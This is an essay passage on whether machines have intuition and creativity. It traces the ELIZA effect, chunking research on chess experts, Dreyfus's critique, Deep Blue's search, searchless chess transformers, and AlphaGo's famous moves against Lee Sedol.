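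Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. People now use "ELIZA effect" to mean the tendency to read understanding into a computer's output because it resembles what a person would say. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, describe anthropomorphism as automatic and unconscious even in people with advanced technical training. They examined hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that describing language models in human terms was common and increasing.

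ELIZA is a case of performance without competence, which a few well-chosen questions can expose, such as those about the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" in Turing's imagined oral examination. Modern models can answer such questions, so people who suspect an ELIZA effect today need harder tests. On these tests, auxiliary factors can make a competent model fail. Someone who worries only about being fooled will tend to treat every failure as evidence that the model lacks competence.

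The two errors also have a common source in the use of benchmarks designed for humans. Ibrahim and Cheng list this practice among the field's anthropomorphic assumptions, while Millière and Rathkopf would call it anthropocentric if nobody had justified it. Both descriptions can be right, because we are tempted to credit a machine that scores well on a human test with everything that usually accompanies that score in a person, and to deny a machine all of it when it scores badly.

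### Strange intelligence and the human yardstick

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, develop this point into a theory. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weigh success in one against another, so any single scale from stupid to brilliant is arbitrary. They call intelligence familiar if it resembles ours, either in what it achieves or in how it works. Strange intelligence has a different pattern and can combine superhuman ability with mistakes few people would make, sometimes within one subject.

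If they are right, a bizarre mistake does not by itself show that a system lacks broad ability. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as proof that we cannot see. Nor does a high score on an intelligence test prove that a machine has broad ability. Such a score may go along with other abilities in people, but we can't assume that it does in something built differently.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel probably overstate how separate human abilities are. They rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory that people have several separate intelligences, but psychologists have found for more than a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers can measure whether machines' abilities are correlated too. A defender could also use Chilson and Schwitzgebel's theory to excuse every failure as strange. They guard against this by claiming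 only that isolated failures prove little, so many failures across a range of tasks would still show that a system is narrow.

Humans are the only undisputed example of thinking that uses language, and language models learn from text that humans wrote, so some would object that we have to measure machines by ourselves. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, but they argue that these should guide the search without becoming conditions that every mind must satisfy. If we define an ability partly by the material that produces it in humans, a silicon machine fails by definition and no experiment could change that. They propose comparing human and machine methods at a level abstract enough to leave out the material, and revising our list of abilities as we learn what the machines do.

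This answers the part of the objection about human examples, at least for abilities such as grammar and analogy. Someone who thinks that feeling depends on living tissue will not accept that the material can be left out, and Jefferson would have said that this leaves out the main thing. The part about training text justifies giving models unfamiliar problems and holding them to a stricter standard than we apply to ourselves. A model that has learnt from the writings of people who can reason may give a correct answer by repeating one of them, so good performance on a familiar problem is weaker evidence of competence in a model than in a person, who has read far less.

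## Intuition in chess: recognition, calculation and Deep Blue

People who doubted that machines could think often named intuition as the missing ability, and chess masters seem to have plenty of it. A master sees a promising move in an unfamiliar position at once, often without being able to say why. Machines now play much better than any master, but whether they use intuition depends on what intuition is.

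### Definitions that can be tested

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence, wrote in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992) that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." In his account, a situation provides a cue, the cue leads the expert to something stored in memory, and that memory supplies the answer.

Much of the evidence came from a memory experiment in *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), which tested a master, a good club player and a beginner. In one task, the player copied a position from a board in plain view, and Chase and Simon recorded each glance back at it. In the other, taken from the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, the player saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. With positions from real games, which had about two dozen pieces, the master placed about sixteen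 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner.

Chase and Simon concluded that the master remembered familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, rather than simply having a better memory. The beginner had to remember single pieces. The players put pieces down in bursts, and a pause of more than two seconds seemed to mark the end of a chunk. *Expert Chess Memory*, a later repeat of the experiment, confirmed that players use chunks, though its masters used much larger ones than the 1973 master. The 1973 study tested only three players, a very small sample. Later experiments have found that strong players keep a slight advantage even on random positions, but the large difference on real positions has held up.

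There is evidence that recognition helps players find good moves as well as remember positions. De Groot found that grandmasters quickly picked out the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered the best ones. According to a passage on expert judgment posted by the website Farnam Street, grandmasters who have to play very quickly almost always keep at least a master's strength, although they have time for little except reacting to what they first notice.

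Recognition can go wrong, and in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when we should trust it. Kahneman had spent his career studying the errors of intuition and Klein its successes, for example among fire commanders. They agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide, and that intuition can be trusted only if the environment contains reliable cues and the person has had enough opportunity to learn them. A nurse who senses that a newborn has an infection before the blood test shows it may satisfy both conditions. A trader with a hunch about a share price does not, because the price would already reflect any public information that predicted it.

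Chess satisfies both conditions. Kahneman and Klein cite estimates that a master needs about 10,000 hours of practice and acquires 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Neither the conditions nor Simon's definition requires a brain, so a machine could have intuition in this sense. The definition is a little too broad, since a program that looked up stored positions in a table would also be "recognising" them. A fair test therefore has to use positions that are new to the machine and prevent it from working out the answer by search.

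The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus agreed with Simon that chess masters don't calculate their way to most of their moves, but he rejected Simon's explanation. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow rules and experts no longer do. In their account, an expert with deep experience of many situations just sees what the present one calls for, as a practised driver does at a bend. On this view, intuition is the skilled coping of someone who has a body and cares about things, and no set of rules captures it.

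The Dreyfus brothers also ran a test, in which they asked Julio Kaplan, an international master, to add up numbers that he heard at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own. This is good evidence that he didn't depend on conscious calculation, but the result fits Simon's account equally well, because recognising a pattern takes no conscious effort either. A test that could separate the two accounts would need a player that has learnt to recognise patterns but has no body and no concerns.

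### What Dreyfus wrote in 1965

Dreyfus's most famous remark about chess comes from *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper he wrote for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Dreyfus pointed out that the program Simon had written with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", he wrote, two years before Simon's deadline. This was a claim about what programs could not yet do, and it fairly described the ones he knew.

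The paper also makes a stronger claim, for which Dreyfus gave two arguments. One starts from a transcript of a player thinking aloud. The player notices that his opponent's rook is undefended, and then works out how to attack it. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working out "counting out". Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves estimated that people consider fewer than a hundred positions before a move, so the player can't have found the rook by going through all the possibilities. If he had done so unconsciously, it would be odd for him to switch to a slow conscious method halfway. Dreyfus concluded that zeroing in is a different process, in which the whole board influences what catches the player's eye, and he thought computers could only count out. He took this view of zeroing in partly from Michael Polanyi, one of Turing's opponents at the Manchester seminar.

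His other argument was about how programs judge positions. A program cannot follow every line of play to the end, so it needs to judge the positions where it stops, for example by checking whether a piece is in danger. Whether a piece is in danger depends on which pieces defend it, who is ahead and whether either side can force mate, and some of these depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus argued that a crude definition of danger would lead to crude play, while a complete one would be circular. The limits of such programs would then be "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice".

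Dreyfus put chess and Go in a class of activities that digital computers could simulate "to only a small extent". He thought real progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". He therefore ruled out only one method by which a machine might play well, though that method included everything a digital computer does. He even thought that a person who did the "zeroing in" and left the "counting out" to a computer would be "a formidable opponent".

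Some reports of Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess were accurate. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, a magazine piece in June 1966 reported him as saying that no computer could yet play a decent game. But Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* (1970) quoted the remark and added that Dreyfus appeared to mean that no program ever would, which changed a claim about existing programs into a prediction.

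In 1967 Dreyfus played Mac Hack VI, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and lost. A newsletter for AI researchers ran a headline to the effect that a ten-year-old could beat the machine, but the machine could beat Dreyfus. The loss showed that his remark about amateur chess was out of date, though not that it had been false in 1965. Mac Hack used about fifty rules of thumb to choose which moves to examine, exactly the sort of rules that Dreyfus expected to fail. But its win didn't refute his stronger claim, because he was a weak player, and a program could beat a weak player while still simulating chess "to only a small extent".

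### Hofstadter's prediction

Douglas Hofstadter, who devised the letter puzzles that Webb and Mitchell later argued over, made a prediction about chess that was easier to refute. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. He thought some programs might be able to, but they would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people. One might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

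This is another "not by this method" claim, and it was a reasonable guess in 1979. Hofstadter knew de Groot's work on how masters see the board. He had also seen predictions of a computer champion pushed back for two decades, which prompted Hofstadter's Law, that things always take longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's Law into account. He wrongly assumed that a machine would need the same abilities as people to play world-class chess.

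### How Deep Blue won

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York, with two wins, one loss and three draws. No computer had beaten a reigning world champion in a match before (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, *Chessformer*, 2026). The win came nearly forty years after Simon predicted that it would happen within ten.

Deep Blue's designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, described the machine in a 2002 paper. At each turn it considered its possible moves, the possible replies, the answers to those replies and so on. It scored the positions at the end of these lines and worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose the move that was best for itself. If one reply was enough to show that a move was worse than another it had already examined, it could skip the remaining replies. It also followed some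 lines much further than others, for instance where a player had only one good answer.

Deep Blue had 480 special-purpose chess chips and examined an average of about 126 million positions a second during the match, or about 23 billion in three minutes. A person considers fewer than a hundred in that time. To score a position, the chips checked for about 8,000 features, such as a rook on an open file or an exposed king, and added up their values. People had chosen the features and set most of the values, with advice from grandmasters. Deep Blue also had a library of openings and tables of perfect play for endings with very few pieces.

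Deep Blue's definition of danger was crude, as Dreyfus said it would have to be, but a program that looks far enough ahead hardly needs a good one. If a piece is in danger for some subtle reason, the search usually reaches a position where the piece has been captured, and even a crude score reflects the loss. Dreyfus was wrong to assume that crude definitions lead to crude play. Deep Blue's victory did not refute his claim that computers cannot zero in, because the program won without doing so.

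### "Only brute force"

Hofstadter changed his mind early, after Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in February 1996 in a match the computer went on to lose. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but one could bypass deep thinking in chess, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

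Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, used the same comparison in the same newspaper after the 1997 match to argue the opposite. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. He did not think the machine was very intelligent, because it could only play chess and could not even discuss the game it had just won. But he did not consider its use of search a reason to deny that it was thinking about chess.

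They disagreed about whether thinking is like flying, which anything that stays up under its own power does, or like flapping, which is one way of doing it. The argument was hard to settle because the word "thinking" is vague enough to be used either way. Intuition in Simon's sense is clearly more like flapping, because he defines it as a process, so we can say that Deep Blue had no intuition without being prejudiced against machines. But it would be mechanistic chauvinism to conclude from this that Deep Blue wasn't really good at chess.

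In a 1999 essay in *The New York Review of Books*, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man locked in a room who receives symbols that mean nothing to him and looks up in a rulebook which symbols to send back. Unknown to him, the symbols stand for chess positions and moves, and he wins his games. Searle held that the man doesn't understand chess and neither did Deep Blue, so Kasparov's real opponents were the engineers. This objection would apply equally to a computer that recognised patterns exactly as a master does, so it can't be used to judge whether Deep Blue's brute-force method was worse than Kasparov's.

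Whether "only brute force" was an evasion depends on who said it. Dreyfus had distinguished counting out from zeroing in 32 years before the match, so when he called Deep Blue a counter he was applying a standard he already held. Hofstadter did change his mind about what chess requires, but he said so openly and in response to a real discovery. Before machines played at this level, nobody knew that search could take the place of a champion's judgment. The charge of evasion is fair against people who had treated championship chess as proof of intelligence, whatever the method, and objected to the method only when a machine won. This is the AI effect, which a later section discusses.

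The word "only" is also misleading, because Deep Blue's 8,000 features were patterns too, and choosing them took a good deal of human chess knowledge. But Deep Blue did not use the kind of recognition that Chase and Simon described, in which a master uses familiar patterns to find moves worth considering. It used its features mostly to score positions that its search had already reached.

### The move that Kasparov misread

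Kasparov made the opposite mistake. Near the end of the first game in 1997, which he was winning, Deep Blue moved a rook for no visible reason. That night he and his assistants analyzed the more natural move and found that it also lost, but only after about twenty more moves. They concluded that Deep Blue had calculated that far ahead and rejected the natural move. According to Campbell's account in Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), a bug had left the program unable to select a move, so it picked one at random as a fallback.

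Kasparov resigned the next game in a position that analysts soon afterwards thought he could have drawn. Silver suggests that he had come to believe the machine saw more than it did, which is plausible but impossible to check. Kasparov tended to interpret the machine's play this way. After the 1996 match he wrote in *Time* that he could "smell" a new kind of intelligence across the table, because Deep Blue had given up a pawn as a strong human player might. He later learnt that it had calculated that it would win the pawn back.

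This is anthropomorphic bias, and it misled even the world chess champion. When a person makes a strange move that turns out to have a deep justification, we can usually assume that they saw the justification. A machine may make the same move because of search, recognition or a fault, and someone who has seen only the move cannot tell which. Deep Blue's engineers could tell because they had its records.

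### Chess without search

The clearest test of whether a machine can recognise a good move is to remove its search. AlphaZero and similar programs had already combined a neural network with search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play without searching. They took 10 million games from Lichess, a free chess website, and used Stockfish, the strongest conventional program, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish more than 24 years to produce. A network with 270 million parameters then learnt to predict the estimates from the position and the move alone.

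The network scores each legal move once and plays the one with the highest score, without calculating any replies. An average position has about thirty legal moves, so each turn takes about thirty evaluations, although people often describe the network as playing from a single look at the board. In fast games against people on Lichess it reached a rating of 2895, where the strongest human players are rated around 3000. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, each of which required a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so memorisation can't explain this result.

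The network had several weaknesses:

- It sees only the current position, so it cannot tell that a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. Ruoss and colleagues added a check for this.
- In overwhelming positions many moves look equally good to it, and it can wander between winning plans without finishing any of them. When its top five moves all scored above 99 per cent, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish confirm this and choose among them.
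- It makes occasional tactical mistakes. Against other programs on Lichess its rating was only 2299, perhaps because programs punish such mistakes and don't resign lost games, or perhaps because the two groups of players have ratings that are hard to compare.

The 2895 rating was not entirely free of search, because Stockfish helped, though only once a game was practically won. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, also object to the label "grandmaster", which they think "outruns the evidence". Online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games, where human opponents have time to calculate. The objection is fair, but fast games are a better test of intuition because the human player also has little time to search.

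Later networks need less help. Monroe and colleagues trained one with 191 million parameters to predict the moves that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, chooses after searching. The network processes the position only once to pick a move. In a tournament between programs it was rated 2374, against 2299 for the network of Ruoss and colleagues, and it used less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. Search still improves play considerably. In Ruoss and colleagues' earlier tournament, an older Leela network was rated 2292 without search and 2858 with a modest search. Dreyfus had said that good chess takes both zeroing in and counting out. These results suggest that he was right about most strong players, though Deep Blue played well with very little zeroing in.

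These networks seem to have learnt something more general than a stock of positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that a network trained to imitate moves still followed the rules in positions quite unlike its training data. In Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, it adapted its strategy only partly, but it played nearly as well against people on Lichess as it did in ordinary chess. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example of a network recognising a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break. Fortresses are hard to find by search because the stronger side makes no progress however far ahead the program looks.

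It is less clear that the networks work by recognition internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a Leela network on hard puzzles that it solved. They could read off the player's next move after the opponent's reply from the network's internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy. They then altered the activity at the square where that later move would land. On average, this was enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from, say, 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead of up to seven moves in some positions, and of look-ahead along more than one line of play.

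So "without search" means without a search that anyone programmed. A network with fifteen layers of processing cannot go through thousands of lines one by one, but a sceptic might argue that even a little look-ahead is calculation and therefore rules out intuition. By that standard, Kaplan may not have had intuition either, because nobody has shown that a master's hunches involve no unconscious look-ahead.

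The networks also make mistakes that few good players would. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which a Leela network could give checkmate in one move but gave a pawn capture a higher probability (35.8 per cent) than the mate (28.8 per cent). *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) gives a likely reason for many such failures. The middle layers often ranked the correct move first, and the last layers replaced it with a safer one. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had failed in this way. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that such a network failed to find the right one, although the mistake still makes it a weaker player.

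These networks arguably have intuition in chess by Simon's definition. They use what they learnt from millions of old positions to pick good moves in new ones, and chess meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for machines as well as for people. The networks have no body and nothing at stake, so playing chess intuitively does not require the kind of coping that Dreyfus described, although he may still be right about how people do it. He was also wrong to think that digital computers could not play intuitively, since the networks run on them. But his paper quoted Claude Shannon's hope for a machine that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" instead of step-by-step operations on numbers. That describes neural networks fairly well, even though they work by arithmetic, and nobody has got the same result by writing down a master's rules.

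## Intuition in Go: AlphaGo, move 37 and a weakness that amateurs can use

After Deep Blue's win, people who thought intuition still separated humans from machines could point to Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. These rules are simpler than those of chess, but the method that won at chess failed at Go.

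### Why Go seemed to need intuition

The science writer George Johnson explained why Go was hard for computers in *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game*, published in The New York Times in 1997, less than three months after Kasparov's defeat. A chess player has about 35 legal moves to choose from on average, and a Go player has about 200. Four moves can lead to about 1.5 million positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. Johnson estimated that a computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead in Go, even if it skipped most of the bad lines.

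Speed would not have been enough anyway, because a program also has to judge the positions where its search stops. Chess programs can begin by adding up the values of the pieces. In Go every stone is worth the same, and counting territory is misleading because a single stone can doom a large group that looked secure. Experts sense whether a group is "alive", meaning that the opponent can't capture it, but nobody knew how to turn that sense into a formula. David Fotland's The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest programs of the time, contained about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told Johnson that a reasonably intelligent person could still learn to beat any existing program in a few months.

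Dreyfus argued in 1965 that crude definitions would lead to crude play. Deep Blue's search overcame this problem in chess, but his argument held for much longer in Go. Fotland himself called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go". Johnson wrote that even a decent program would need "the kind of intuitive knowledge that is the hallmark of human intelligence", and that a win over a human champion would be a sign that AI was starting to become "as good as the real thing".

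### Forecasts before 2016

Hut also made the best-known forecast in Johnson's article: "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". He added that it might take even longer. This is a "not yet" claim. His low opinion of the programs of 1997 was fair, but his date was off by about eighty years. In 2016 he told Johnson, in a follow-up article that the Deccan Herald reprinted, that he had been "way off, clearly".

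Others disagreed about how a machine would win. The computer designer Danny Hillis suggested that Go "may be the fruit fly for studying intuition". ChessBase's *Forget chess* quoted him but said a brute-force solution was far more likely to come first, as it had in chess. That prediction was also wrong but, unusually for this history, it underrated how much a machine would need something like intuition.

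In the 2000s programmers got around the problem of judging positions by having the computer play each one out to the end many times, with more or less random moves, and count the wins. In 2009 a program called Fuego used this method to put a leading professional in serious trouble on a small nine-by-nine board, although, as its designers wrote in *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (IEEE Spectrum), it "knew nothing about the game beyond the basic rules". On the full board, such programs still played like amateurs.

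In January 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reported that the program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil the previous October. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap, and people had expected that to take at least another decade. DeepMind, the Google-owned AI company in London that built AlphaGo, had already arranged a match against Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 world titles.

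Opinion was still divided. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* records that the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer compared AlphaGo to a "child prodigy" without experience and expected Lee to win, while Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation gave the two equal chances. Lee Sedol predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, recalled in an interview (Sadler and Regan's *Demis Hassabis, DeepMind and AI*) that Lee believed human intuition was "too advanced for AI to have caught up". Lee had reasonable grounds for thinking that AI was not there yet. He had studied the games against Fan, and Hassabis admits that AlphaGo was still considerably weaker than Lee when DeepMind announced the match. Lee could not have known how much it would improve in a few months.

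### How AlphaGo chooses a move

AlphaGo has a policy network, which proposes moves, a value network, which judges positions, and a tree search that uses both.

Silver and colleagues trained the policy network to predict human players' moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, it was right 57 per cent of the time, against 44.4 per cent for the best earlier system. They then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted the copy to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of their games.

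The value network takes a position and estimates who will win. It failed when Silver and colleagues trained it on complete human games, because consecutive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the results. They solved this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network had played against itself. A single estimate from the value network was then nearly as accurate as playing the position out repeatedly with the policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

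The tree search runs many simulations from the current position. At each step, it follows the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result of that move in the simulations so far, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability that the policy network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore starts with moves that have a high P, and turns to others as the N of those moves grows or if their results are poor. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick playout, and uses the average to update Q for every move on the path. When time is up, it plays the move it has tried most often.

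The policy network is the part of AlphaGo that most resembles intuition as Simon defined it, since features of the position act as cues that bring up moves the network has learnt to associate with them. Playing without search, which is a fair test of recognition, the improved policy network won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The value network estimates which side is ahead instead of suggesting moves. Its estimate is much like an expert's sense that a group is alive, which programmers had failed to write down.

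The tree search is calculation, though AlphaGo needed much less of it than Deep Blue. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan than Deep Blue did against Kasparov, and they describe its approach as "perhaps closer to how humans play". But Pachi played only at the level of a good amateur, so the networks alone had, at most, a strong amateur's intuition. AlphaGo also needed the search to beat professionals.

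### What the later versions did without

AlphaGo Zero, the next version, learned without human games, so one could not object that it only stored the intuition of the people whose games it had studied, as one could with AlphaGo's policy network. In *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with AI*, a lecture at Cambridge, Hassabis (2025) described how such a system learns. It begins with random moves and plays about 100,000 games against itself. A new version learns from these games to predict the moves and the winner, and replaces the old one if it wins at least 55 per cent of a hundred-game match. After 17 or 18 rounds, which take a day or less, the system is stronger than a world champion.

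AlphaGo Zero's intuition can't have come from people. Its network learns to predict the moves that the program chose by searching, so calculation gradually turns into recognition. Something similar presumably happens to a human player who once had to work out a tactic and now just sees it.

AlphaZero did not use the symmetry of the Go board, which DeepMind had built into the earlier versions, and it applied the same method to other games, including chess. This partly answers an objection from Melanie Mitchell, who told Johnson in 2016 that AlphaGo recognises only patterns on Go boards and cannot generalise "even to games similar to Go but with different rules". She added that it needs millions of examples where people seem to need only a few. AlphaZero's method carries over to new games, but it has to learn each one from nothing.

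Mitchell's objection does not show that AlphaGo lacked intuition in Go. Human intuition can be narrow too, since a chess master's superior memory for positions nearly disappears when the pieces are placed at random. But the objection is a good reason to doubt that winning at Go shows general intelligence, and Johnson now doubted it himself. He openly withdrew his old remark about "the real thing," quoting it and writing, "That doesn't seem so true anymore." He revised his view after the machine had passed the test, but I think the revision was mostly justified, because he had assumed that a machine with intuition in Go would have it elsewhere, and AlphaGo showed that a machine can have it in Go alone.

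### Move 37

AlphaGo beat Lee by four games to one in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a black stone diagonally next to a lone white one, a move Go players call a shoulder hit. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes Cade Metz's report in *Wired* that the commentators "couldn't even begin to evaluate the merits of the move". Some thought the move had been entered by mistake. Fan Hui said, "It's not a human move." According to a longer extract from the report, posted by the blogger rfmcdonald, Fan found the move odd at first and then kept calling it beautiful.

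The move looked wrong because AlphaGo pressed from the fifth line on a white stone on the fourth line from the edge, which lets White take a good deal of secure territory along the side. Players had long thought this was too much to give up. In return, AlphaGo got influence over the centre. In the blog post *Artificial general intelligence*, about a talk that Hassabis gave at MIT, James Thompson (2016) says the benefit came about 50 moves later, whereas Hassabis said in 2025 that AlphaGo's stone decided the game a hundred moves later.

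It is hard to say how much move 37 contributed to the win. Hassabis posted professionals' comments after each game in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). Michael Redmond praised a "beautiful, innovative game", but Yoo Changhyuk thought Lee lost because of mistakes he made late in the game, when he was short of time. A single win shows at most that the move was playable, though professionals later took AlphaGo's ideas seriously enough to copy them.

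Google reported that, on DeepMind's data, there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played the move. This figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was, but it also suggests how AlphaGo found it. In the published design, the search initially favours moves that the network trained to predict human play rates as likely. A move with a probability of 30 per cent starts with a bonus 3,000 times as large as a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the version that played Lee worked in the same way, move 37 began far down the list and rose because the simulations that included it kept turning out well. In that case, AlphaGo played its most famous move even though the part that most resembles a master's intuition had rated it as very unlikely. The value network's evaluation of the resulting positions may still count as intuitive, but it could evaluate them only after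 the search had reached them.

In a statement on Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, Lee later said that he had thought AlphaGo was "based on probability calculation" and was "merely a machine" until he saw this move. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he concluded. AlphaGo does work by calculating probabilities, as he had thought, but he gave up the assumption that such calculation could produce nothing creative.

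Mind Matters' *Why AI Appears To Create Things* (2019) objects that AlphaGo showed no more creative insight in its winning move than in its pedestrian ones. The same procedure did produce both, but the same brain produces a composer's best tune and the forgettable ones, and we don't usually conclude that the best tune took no creativity. To make the objection work, a critic would have to say what process a creative move requires and show that AlphaGo lacked it. The philosopher Marta Halina does something like this by comparing AlphaGo with animals that solve problems. She credits its tree search with one element of creative problem-solving, trying out scenarios before acting, but finds that AlphaGo can do this in only one domain.

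### Hassabis's definitions

In Thompson's summary, Hassabis defined intuition as "inexpressible implicit knowledge" and creativity as "synthesizing knowledge to produce novel ideas". Both definitions can be applied to move 37.

AlphaGo could not explain the move, and Thompson notes that the team had no technique for showing exactly why AlphaGo chose it. But any machine that cannot speak would also fail to explain itself, so the important word in the first definition is "knowledge". The best evidence of knowledge is that AlphaGo played well in positions it had never seen. On that evidence its networks meet the definition, though move 37 came partly from a search whose steps engineers could record and inspect. The definition also oddly implies that a machine would have less intuition whenever researchers found a way to put some of it into words.

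Move 37 meets the definition of creativity more easily. It was new to the experts, and AlphaGo arrived at it by combining what it had learnt from human games with what it had learnt from playing itself. But the definition doesn't require the idea to be good, and a terrible move might also have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. If we also require the idea to be valuable, move 37 probably still qualifies, because professionals came to admire it and AlphaGo won.

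Hassabis has since set a higher standard for machine creativity. Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, report that in 2023 he distinguished three levels of creativity, which he called interpolation, extrapolation and invention. Google DeepMind (2026) now describes move 37 as a "glimpse" of AI's potential to think outside the box, and says that "true original invention" would mean inventing a game as deep as Go. AlphaGo's makers are unlikely to be prejudiced against it, and they still credit it with a new strategy. Their new standard is reasonable as a description of a higher level of creativity, but it would be absurd as a condition for being creative at all, since hardly any human has invented a game as deep as Go.

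### Move 78

Lee won the fourth game with an equally surprising move. AlphaGo was ahead by about ten points, according to Go Magic's *The Story of AlphaGo*, when Lee played his 78th move. Google gave this move, too, a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Redmond called it "really brilliant", and other players named it "God's Touch". AlphaGo replied with a mistake and never recovered.

DeepMind had half expected this. Hassabis told Sadler and Regan that AlphaGo had what the team called delusions. In complicated fights that depended on exact timing over a long sequence of moves, it sometimes judged that it was winning when it was losing badly. Tests suggested such a position would come up in about one game in five, and the team could not fix the problem before the match. So Lee beat AlphaGo by leading it to a position where its judgment was unreliable.

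People credited Lee with genius for move 78 without asking how he had found it. Anyone who accepts novelty and success as enough in his case needs a reason to ask more of AlphaGo. One possible reason is that we know from the rest of Lee's life that he has ideas, while our only evidence about AlphaGo is its moves. That would justify testing AlphaGo further, but not dismissing move 37.

### What people learnt from the machines

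People could learn little from AlphaGo's games if it were strong only because it calculates further than they can. Hassabis made this point about older chess computers, which win largely because they calculate more lines and don't blunder. If AlphaGo has learnt general ideas about Go, people should be able to learn some of them from its games.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances compared with the program's own choice. They found that human decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made previously unseen moves more often, and such moves became associated with better decisions.

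A weakness of the study is that players who copy a program's usual openings will score well when a similar program rates their moves. But the programs beat all professionals, so their ratings are probably a decent guide to quality. It is less clear how much the players understood. Some may have memorised the new moves, and Shin and colleagues say only that the programs "may have prompted" players to abandon old strategies.

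In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in chess. They searched AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that corresponded to concepts, and kept those that another network could learn and that seemed to be missing from human games. Four top grandmasters then tried positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all did better on further positions of the same kind.

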